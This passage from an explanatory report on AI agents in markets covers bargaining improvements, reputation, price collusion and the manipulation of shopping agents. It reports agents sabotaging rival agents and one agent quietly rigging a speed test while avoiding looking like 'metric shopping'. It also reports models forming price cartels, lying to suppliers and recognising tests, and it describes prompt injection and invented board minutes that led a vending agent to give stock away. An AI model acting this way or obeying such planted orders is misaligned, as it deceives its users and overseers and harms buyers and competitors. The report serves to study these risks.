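| First country demands the desert | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The improvement works as follows:

1. By default, both commissions raise an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, they fight a war that costs each of them 3.
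2. The countries jointly order their commissions not to raise armies. A commission can still demand the desert by sending only the country's leader.
3. They also order the commissions to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it cost each side 3.
4. The commissions now face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices.
5. If both demand the desert, there is no war and each country really gets 1.

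In the table's symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that the instructions can't leave them worse off, even without knowing those numbers. But the instructions must be visible to both sides, bind the commissions, and apply only if the other country gives the same ones. Otherwise, either country could gain by secretly raising an army. The argument also assumes that commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

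The café's surrogate goal works the same way. The agents bargain as if the harm were real, but a harmless event replaces it. Another version is renegotiation, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé analyse in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In renegotiation, the programs make their usual demands and, if these clash, move to an outcome that both sides prefer to the clash.

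### How they can fail

The most serious danger is that making clashes less harmful encourages people to take more risks. In the bicycle example, each agent could commit to taking 35 of the 40. If both committed, there was no sale, and in the symmetric equilibrium each gained 8.75 on average. If they now agree that each will get 5 after such a clash, for example by trading at 80 and each giving away 15, an agent gets the same from a clash as from giving way. If they commit as often as before, each side's average gain rises to about 11.6. But committing is now never worse than staying flexible, and if both therefore commit every time, each gets only 5, less than the 8.75 it averaged without the agreement.

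So each side will want proof that the other isn't demanding more because failure would now do less harm. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two versions of this requirement. An agent's demands could be the same as if the other side had declined to take part, or the same as if the agent had known from the start that the other side would decline. Both are hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in a different situation. For the same reason, the Center suspects that a surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitments. People have less reason to be careful when setting demands if they know that only money will be lost than if real harm is possible.

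*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes a way to keep the incentives the same. In the bicycle example, the two sides would agree that if both agents commit, the sale goes ahead but an outsider receives the whole 40. Each side still gains nothing from a clash, so the agents have no new reason to commit. The two sides sell the outsider this right in advance. Since clashes happen 56% of the time, the right is worth 22.50, or 11.25 to each side, which brings their average gains to 20 each. The outsider must have no influence over the agents, the two sides must make no other commitments before the sale, and the price should stay hidden until they have finished bargaining.

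Agents can also disagree about which improvement to use. One might propose that each side gets 5 after a clash, while the other wants 5 for its opponent and 20 for itself, so they would have to bargain over the improvement too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 to 9 options per player, and found that letting players pay each other made improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, since payments can move the gains from one player to the other.

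Finally, someone may have ruled out the improvement too early. For example, an agent already bound to post the reviews can't switch to burning money. The Center also worries about rules that developers adopt for good reasons, such as forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, and suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. This exception is risky because an AI with bad goals could also claim to be adopting a harmless one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has begun testing whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements. It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material.

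### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also harm each other without anyone making a threat. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic describes an experiment in which three copies of a model worked on one piece of software. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

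With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and sometimes disguised this. Anthropic sorted the endings into *force* (one agent locked the others out), *passivity* (all but one gave up) and *truce* (all of them agreed on a resolution), though some runs never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or not at all. In the more successful runs, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many then apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. But some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview reached a truce only after one agent had won by force and later given the others their access back. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily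 better coordinated, and can take forceful action more quickly.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to avoid being "seen as metric shopping". The Rust agent won, and the others accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

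This ended the conflict but served the losing users poorly. At most one of the three users could get the language they had asked for, and the agents had no authority to decide which one. The losing agents also accepted a test that a rival had helped to design in its own favour. A buyer whose agent settled a dispute over 20 in this way would have good reason to complain, even if the agent had been polite. The agents could have ended the fight without conceding anything by stopping the sabotage and asking the users.

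The experiment is good evidence that conflict can escalate from instructions that are harmless on their own. It is much weaker evidence about threats in markets, because it had no payments, no demands for money and no principals who would gain from extortion. Locking out a rival directly helped an agent finish its task, whereas the café's blackmailer gains nothing from posting the reviews and profits only if enough people pay.

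The agents were also copies of one model, which may make it easier for them to understand each other and agree on a truce. A forum post about the experiment, also titled *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, leaves open whether the truces emerged on their own or Anthropic had trained the model to cooperate. Either way, a seller's agent from another developer may behave quite differently, especially if its principal has told it to get another 20 by any means that works.

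## Repeated dealings: reputation, cooperation and collusion

A seller's agent may treat a buyer better if it expects to need her business again next month. Game theorists study this effect with the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, in which the same two parties repeatedly choose between cooperating and cheating.

In the one-off sale at a price of 80 from the section on commitments, each side does best by cheating. Each gains 20 if both are honest, but a buyer who cheats an honest seller gains 100, and a seller who cheats an honest buyer gains 80.

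Now suppose the buyer runs a hire shop and needs a bicycle from this seller every month. Each side trades honestly until the other cheats, then never trades with them again. If d is the discount factor from one month to the next, honest trade is worth 20 + 20d + 20d² + … = 20/(1 − d) to each side. Cheating gains the buyer 100 once and nothing afterwards, so she should stay honest if d is at least 0.8. The seller, who could gain only 80 by cheating, should stay honest if d is at least 0.75.

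The discount factor here has to include the chance that there will be another deal. Suppose a gain next month is worth 0.99 of a gain today, but there is a one in four chance that the current deal is the last. The effective factor is then about 0.74, and both sides should cheat. Cooperation is even harder to sustain if both know in advance which deal will be the last. Neither has a reason to be honest in the final month, so honesty in the month before can't earn any reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. In experiments, people still often cooperate until near the end.

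A result called the *folk theorem* generalises this. If the parties are patient enough and can see each other's past actions, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each party more than the others could hold it down to. Tennenholtz found much the same range of equilibria for programs that read each other's code. In both settings, the range includes honest trade at any price between 60 and 100. The parties need more patience when the price is lopsided. At a price of 95, the buyer gains only 5 a month from honest trade, so she needs a discount factor of at least 0.95 to keep paying. Cheating every month is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

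### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, to find out which strategies do well in practice (*The Evolution of Cooperation*, 1984). Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 entries, and it won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again. Nearly all the top programs in both tournaments were "nice", meaning that they were never the first to cheat. Axelrod also credited Tit for Tat's success to how quickly it retaliated, how readily it forgave and how easy it was to understand.

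Tit for Tat never outscores the opponent it is playing, but it won on total points because it sustained cooperation with most of the programs that entered. A different set of entrants could have favoured another strategy. Tit for Tat also handles accidents badly. Suppose a buyer and seller both play it, and the buyer mistakes a bicycle lost by the courier for cheating. They will take turns punishing each other until another accident breaks the pattern or one of them lets a defection go unpunished. AI agents make such mistakes too, as when the agents with incompatible instructions took each other for saboteurs.

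When Anthropic had copies of one model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't explain the timing. Each copy may have looked for the best moment to cheat, just before the others would, and they all found the same one. An agent that knows it faces a copy could instead reason that the copy will do whatever it does, so cheating can't succeed, but these agents apparently didn't reason this way.

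### What a reputation attaches to

Most people buy only one bicycle from any given seller. Reputation can still make cheating costly, because a seller who cheats one buyer loses others who hear about it. Buyers who share their records of a seller become, in effect, one repeat customer. If most buyers use the same shopping assistant, its supplier could keep the records for them.

But a record of past behavior is useful only if it can be tied to a particular agent, and an owner can copy an agent, rename it or switch it to another model between messages. Anthropic writes that agents "enter the market with no reputation to lose".

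| A reputation could attach to | What it would tell a counterparty | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The instance, a single running copy | How this copy has behaved so far | The owner can delete it and start another |
| The principal | Whether this person or company pays and delivers | The agent may not reveal whom it represents |
| The model | General habits in bargaining | A private prompt or an update can change them |
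| The developer | How carefully it trains and tests its models | It says little about one particular deal |

A record of past dealings should usually attach to the principal, who keeps the proceeds of cheating and is the one a court can order to pay. But a buyer's record may reveal her private information. A seller who can see that she paid 95 for her last bicycle has little reason to accept 80 for the next.

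A reputation attached to a model creates a different problem, because all the model's users share it. If one of a million users has the model keep a buyer's money, that user gains 80, while the loss of trust falls on all million. The developer loses more than any single user does, so it has the best reason to train the model to be honest.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed how replaceable names affect cooperation. If a new name costs nothing, a cheat can return posing as a newcomer, so traders can't safely treat newcomers well. They showed that a lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a record. They also proved that, in a large market where people sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium does much better as long as new names are free.

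The dues can be large. Suppose a new name costs its owner F, either in fees or in bad early deals. The monthly seller gains 60 more by keeping the money than by sending the bicycle, but must then pay F next month to keep trading. If his discount factor is 0.9, F deters him from cheating only if 0.9 × F is at least 60, so F must be at least about 67. An honest seller also pays F, which takes a third of the 200 that honest trade is worth to him. Someone with a single bicycle to sell would not enter the market, because he would gain only 20 from the sale.

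Friedman and Resnick proposed instead that each person get one free name per market, which they could not replace, with encryption hiding which name belongs to whom. For AI agents, the limit would have to be one name per principal, because a principal can create any number of instances.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents whose identities aren't tied to anyone accountable. Whoever controls such an agent weighs the future value of its reputation against what the agent could gain by cheating now. If a new identity is easy enough to get, reputation alone may not keep the agent honest. The controller may also be able to run several agents at once.

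### Identity schemes for agents

Several proposals aim to make identities harder to discard. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that there is no reliable way to tell apart thousands of agents with the same structure. It proposes combining a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic identity and a record of who is liable for what the agent does. The liability record seems the most useful part for a bicycle buyer, who mainly needs to know whom to pursue if the bicycle doesn't arrive.

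*The Agent Economy* (2026) would let agents prove which model they run without revealing its details, and would attach lasting records of misconduct to them. Agents could also stake their reputation as collateral, so that a default would damage it. The paper proposes separate reputations for separate kinds of work, since an agent that reviews code well may be poor at writing fiction. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a system that gives each agent or service one standard identity so that ratings from different users can be combined. Older ratings gradually count for less, and scores based on few ratings are kept conservative, which limits the effect of a handful of fake ratings.

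Early experience with an open registry is discouraging. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and their reputations on blockchains. Most of the registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. On all three blockchains studied, people were using multiple fake identities to manipulate reputations (a Sybil attack). The study recommends accepting feedback only from verifiable interactions and making influence more expensive when more is at stake.

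Both measures are needed. Suppose a marketplace accepts reviews only from completed sales and takes a 5% fee. A dishonest seller can fake the sale of a bicycle to himself for 80, pay the fee of 4, and post a review. Ten glowing reviews cost him 40, half of the 80 he gains by cheating one real buyer.

### How the same threat keeps prices high

The fear of losing future business can keep a cartel together, just as it can keep traders honest. Suppose several shops sell the same bicycle, which costs each of them 60, and 24 buyers a week would each pay up to 100. If every shop charges 100, they share a weekly profit of 24 × 40 = 960. A shop that charges 99 instead gets every buyer and earns 24 × 39 = 936 by itself that week. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to 60 for good, no shop makes a profit after that.

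With n equal shops, keeping to the high price is worth 960/n a week to each shop, or (960/n)/(1 − d) in total. Undercutting is worth 960 once. The high price therefore holds if d is at least 1 − 1/n.

| Shops | Weekly profit each at a price of 100 | Lowest discount factor that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 480 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 320 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.875 |

More shops make a cartel harder to sustain, but a business can easily meet these thresholds. A weekly discount factor of 0.875 means valuing money an eighth less if it arrives a week later. With a factor of 0.99, eight shops could sustain the price even if they took 13 weeks to notice an undercutter. Software that checks prices every few minutes would notice far sooner, so impatience is hardly an obstacle.

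The main obstacles to collusion are agreeing on a price and noticing when someone departs from it. Public price lists make both easier. Haggling makes secret price cuts easier, since a shop can advertise 100 and let its agent sell for 90 in a private conversation.

Differences between shops also make collusion harder. Each shop needs a share of the profit of at least 1 minus its discount factor. If two shops have a factor of 0.9 and a third, short of cash, has 0.5, an equal split gives the third too little, so it will undercut the others. They could let it have half the customers and keep a quarter each, but that is hard to arrange without talking.

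### Pricing programs that learned to collude

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. In the main simulations with two firms, they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

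The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked whether language models could do it without the long training. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they saw the training time and the risk that competitors would exploit the programs as practical barriers to the older method. Their agents had only a short instruction to maximise profit, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that they reached prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. Baronchelli points out that small, innocent-looking changes in the instruction's wording altered how far prices rose.

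In an August 2026 experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents each bought at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

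Anthropic describes both the agreements on minimum prices and the price matching as collusion. The agreements clearly are, but the matching is more ambiguous, because sellers of identical goods in fierce competition also charge the same price, just above 10. The level of the matched prices would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for mostly testing identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Real competitors often buy their software from different vendors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tests mixtures of different models in markets with more than two firms. It finds that models of roughly equal ability differ widely in how they compete, and that a single participant can determine how high prices go or how stable they are. A shop's customers may therefore pay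 more or less depending on which agent a rival shop uses.

Collusion may continue even after its cause is removed. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents that kept a full history of their dealings. The collusion persisted when the researchers took away the reward for colluding or replaced one of the partners. If that carries over to pricing, a shop that wants to stop its agent from colluding may have to erase the agent's memory as well as change its instructions.

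### Price-fixing among vending machines

Longer simulations give agents more freedom. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, finds its own suppliers by email, and has a simulated year to make money. It is told that only the final bank balance counts. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

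| Games reported in 2026 | Models | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | The models agreed on minimum prices and repeatedly broke the agreements |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on the June games. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two models with the same tendency would differ that much about one time in ten, so the gap is at best weak evidence that Fable 5 is more prone to collude. Despite colluding,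 Fable 5 finished last in the Arena.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a cartel that failed in July. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report Sol to the simulated management, then cut its own price to $2.14. Sol responded by asking management to penalise Opus 5. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3.

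Sol's price cut makes sense given how mildly Opus 5 responded. In the bicycle shop model, an undercutter loses all its future profit. Sol won its rivals' customers for a while, and because Opus 5 only matched the new price, Sol lost just one cent a bottle in the long run. When the members of a cartel respond to price cuts only by matching them, each member has a reason to cut first.

Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but by September the behaviour had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games with an average balance of $10,530, so a model could do well in them without a cartel. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone ($9,235 against $11,182), but those runs had no competitors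 to collude with. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all still lied to their suppliers.

Claude Opus's record in July did not predict its behaviour two months later, which limits how far a model's reputation can be trusted. Four games is also a small sample, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified Vending-Bench as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. Recognising a test could make a model behave better than it would in a real market, because it expects someone to check. It could also make the model behave worse, because it believes nobody will get hurt, which is how Fable 5 justified not paying customers.

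### When cooperation hurts outsiders

When a hire shop and its supplier trade every month, the habits that Axelrod praised benefit both without harming anyone else. Competing sellers who adopt the same habits take money from their customers. Suppose the most that each of 40 buyers will pay for a bicycle is spread evenly between 60 and 100, and several shops can supply bicycles at a cost of 60 each. Competition brings the price down to about 60, and the buyers gain 800 in total. A cartel would gain most by charging 80, at which price only 20 buyers remain. The shops then gain 400 and the buyers 200. Of the 600 that the buyers lose, 400 goes to the shops. The other 200 goes to nobody, because 20 people who would have paid more than a bicycle costs to supply go without one.

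Buyers can collude too. If five buyers' agents agree that only one of them will approach each seller, someone selling a bicycle who could have got nearly 100 for it may have to accept much less. In *SCARCE* (2026), where coding agents bargained over slots in a shared schedule, some formed coalitions and gave slots to favoured partners even though other agents had similar claims. Platforms and sellers may also end up working together against a shopper without any agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

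An agent could follow a simple rule: cooperate with the party it trades with, but don't coordinate prices with its principal's competitors. Loyalty to the principal also supports this rule for explicit agreements, because a shop caught in a cartel can face fines and lawsuits. But when agents keep prices high just by watching each other, the principal usually gains and faces little legal risk. A developer whose model serves both shops and shoppers then has to decide which group to favor.

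### What competition law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and competitors who agree on a price violate it even if the price is reasonable. Sellers generally don't violate it if they watch each other and charge the same high price without agreeing to. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but still lets companies adapt to what they see their rivals doing.

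The private channel in Anthropic's experiment is therefore legally important. Agents that write to each other and settle on a minimum price have done what members of a human cartel do. If they only read a public board, they are more like two petrol stations that can see each other's prices, even if their customers pay just as much. American companies are generally liable when an employee fixes prices, even if company policy forbids it. Courts may well treat a company's software the same way, but that is less certain.

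The main cases about sellers who share a vendor concern older kinds of software. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used their confidential data to push rents up. In November 2025, RealPage agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to a settlement that restricts its use of such data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit held in August 2025 that buying software from the same vendor did not by itself restrain trade. On appeal, the guests no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with each other.

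Some states have since tightened their rules. A California law in force since January 2026 covers *common pricing algorithms*, which two or more parties use and which draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it bans coercing someone into adopting its recommendations. It also makes it easier to bring a case, but sellers who adopt the software freely violate this law only if they are part of a conspiracy. New York has restricted landlords' use of software that combines several owners' data to recommend rents. Competition authorities in Canada, Poland and Brazil were paying closer attention to algorithmic pricing by the end of 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up*.

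These rules fit poorly when two shops' agents run on the same general-purpose model. The shops may share no data and receive no common recommendation, yet their agents can have the same tendencies. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how a vendor could strengthen those tendencies. The researchers' software wrote one set of instructions for two competing agents, starting from a blank prompt and revising it over many rounds of play. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and the revised instructions produced stable collusion. A vendor that improved its pricing assistant this way, using data from competing customers, might raise prices for everyone without any agreement between shops.

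In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of keeping parallel pricing legal. He argued that a seller with few rivals can't sensibly ignore how they will respond, and that a court ordering it to ignore them would in effect be setting prices. The argument is weaker for software. Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing programs that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing rivals, since investigators can test a program in ways they can't test a manager. They could simulate a rival's price cut and see whether the program retaliates, much as Calvano and colleagues did.

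Such a test would miss some cases. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes a finding that two pricing strategies can be in equilibrium at close to the monopoly price even though neither contains a threat. Investigators who found no retaliation would have to judge the price levels instead, and in the bicycle market they would have to decide how far above 60 a shop may go.

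## How counterparties manipulate agents

When buyers use agents, a single shop may be able to charge more by changing what those agents believe or do, whereas a price cartel works only while every shop in it keeps to the agreed price.

Suppose a shop sells bicycles to 1,000 buyers' agents a year at 80 each and wants to charge 95. It could fit better parts that cost 12 per bicycle and make each one worth 15 more to the buyer, for an extra profit of 3,000. Or it could spend 500 looking for a message that gets half of the agents to pay 95 for the same bicycle, for an extra profit of 7,000. The shop pays for this search only once because copies of one model tend to respond alike, whereas a salesman has to persuade human customers one at a time.

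Sellers have at least four ways to do this.

| Method | What a bicycle seller might do | What protects the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Flatter the agent, plead, or repeat a request until it gives in | A price limit that no conversation can change |
| False claims | Say that another buyer has offered 90 | Evidence from a source the seller doesn't control |
| Exploiting a known bias | Answer first, because the agent usually takes the first offer | Waiting for several offers before choosing |
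| Prompt injection | Hide text in the listing that the agent mistakes for an order | Treating whatever the seller writes as information only |

Persuasion is hard to forbid because it can be useful to the buyer. If a seller truthfully says that a bicycle has new brakes, the buyer's agent should be willing to pay more. It is also hard to forbid sellers from exploiting an agent's bias toward quick replies, because answering quickly is normally good service.

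*Prompt injection* means planting text in what an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. It can work because a language model receives its principal's orders and the seller's listing as one stream of text, and has to work out which parts to obey. A shopping agent is exposed to this risk because it has to read what sellers write. Anthropic points out that every web page, advertisement and embedded document can carry such instructions, and that an attacker who gains influence over a browser agent can use it to fill in forms and click buttons. Some entrants in an MIT negotiation competition tried injection (see "Which traits make an effective negotiating agent").

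### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

One of the fullest accounts of people manipulating a trading agent comes from a snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, named Claudius, choose the shop's stock, set prices and deal with customers. The customers were Anthropic staff, and many of them enjoyed testing Claudius.

The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. According to Anthropic's report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, staff cajoled Claudius over Slack into issuing discount codes, which many other people then used to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Enthusiastic customers had asked for the cubes, but nobody had to deceive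 Claudius about the cost, because it set prices without doing any research.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the experiment, in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but its promises were more realistic. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for everything in stock and collect a customer's money before placing an order.

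A second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic notes that Seymour Cash used the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. For the same reason, a buyer who has a second copy of her agent approve its purchases may get little protection.

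Staff could still talk the improved shopkeeper, Claudius, into strange decisions. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. Claudius then confused naming the agent with choosing a leader and announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

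Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The model, tools and instructions all changed, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the shop's recovery. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain part of the improvement.

### The newsroom machine

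In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. Joanna Stern described the three-week experiment in an article that To Vima republished. The first version kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the conversation. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Her colleague Rob Barry then cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

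The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, refused to cut prices for a while. Long then produced a document stating that the business existed partly to bring fun and joy to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. After some discussion, both agents accepted this, and everything was free again.

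Long changed what the agents believed about who was in charge and what the shop was for, instead of arguing for a lower price. They then gave away the stock because they thought they were obeying orders. This is close to prompt injection, except that she openly gave them the false orders in an ordinary document. A rule that no customer's document could change prices would have stopped her, whatever the agents believed.

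Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its rules as its conversations grew longer. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the one it offers the public. Few customers would spend hours messaging a vending machine for free snacks, but that is less reassuring for a shop whose customers send agents, since an agent can easily write 140 messages.

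### Agents that take the first offer

Sellers' agents can also exploit buyers' agents, even by accident. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the items' average price if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for the one it chose.

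Models chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and in many cases almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%) when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, their mildest case. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time.

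If the rival proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one. But once businesses know that agents tend to do this, they gain more by answering faster than by improving what they sell. A bicycle seller whose agent answers within a second could make the sale at 99, even if another seller would have asked for 75 a minute later.

When agents received 100 search results instead of three, their customers' total gain fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and only 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact less suitable businesses and accept their early proposals. If so, a seller could profit by advertising one overpriced bicycle under many names.

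The researchers then had businesses add manipulative text to their descriptions. Some used familiar sales tricks (fake awards, invented reviews and scares about rivals), and others used mild or strong prompt injections.

| Customer's agent | Effect of sales tricks | Effect of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | The strong version won 1.6 of 3 possible payments, on average, among restaurants |
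| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often won every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models | More payments, especially after fake awards and invented reviews | Often won every payment |

Sonnet 4.5 resisted every trick in this market, but it was among the worst at waiting for a better offer, and it also ran the second newsroom machine. One likely reason for the difference is that the businesses' text was fixed and plainly came from a seller, while the journalists could change their approach after each refusal and posed as people with authority over the shop. An agent's resistance to one kind of manipulation is therefore weak evidence that it will resist others.

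The marketplace results only cover models up to 2025, so they don't show whether newer ones still take the first offer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly in Microsoft's later price test, which suggests that some newer models still accept bad terms. Developers have tested newer models on false claims and prompt injection.

### Trusting too much and too little

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on false claims. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported part of the truth, and their reports overlapped, but one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find the liar by noticing which reports contradicted the others.

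Anthropic compared each model with a simple policy of believing everyone and an ideal policy of ignoring only unreliable sources. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two. In the routing task, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time as the liar became less truthful, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

An agent haggling over one bicycle is often in a worse position than the agent in that experiment, because it has no second scout to contradict the seller. If the seller says another buyer has offered 90, the agent can look up what similar bicycles have sold for to judge how plausible the claim is, but it may never learn whether the other buyer exists.

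A companion experiment by Anthropic suggests that being more suspicious of everyone isn't a good defense against manipulation. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or in buying a property. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while each fact favoring the right one was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other models did so in 17% to 36% of trials, which is worse than chance. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, in which people either don't mention what only they know or don't press it once the others agree.

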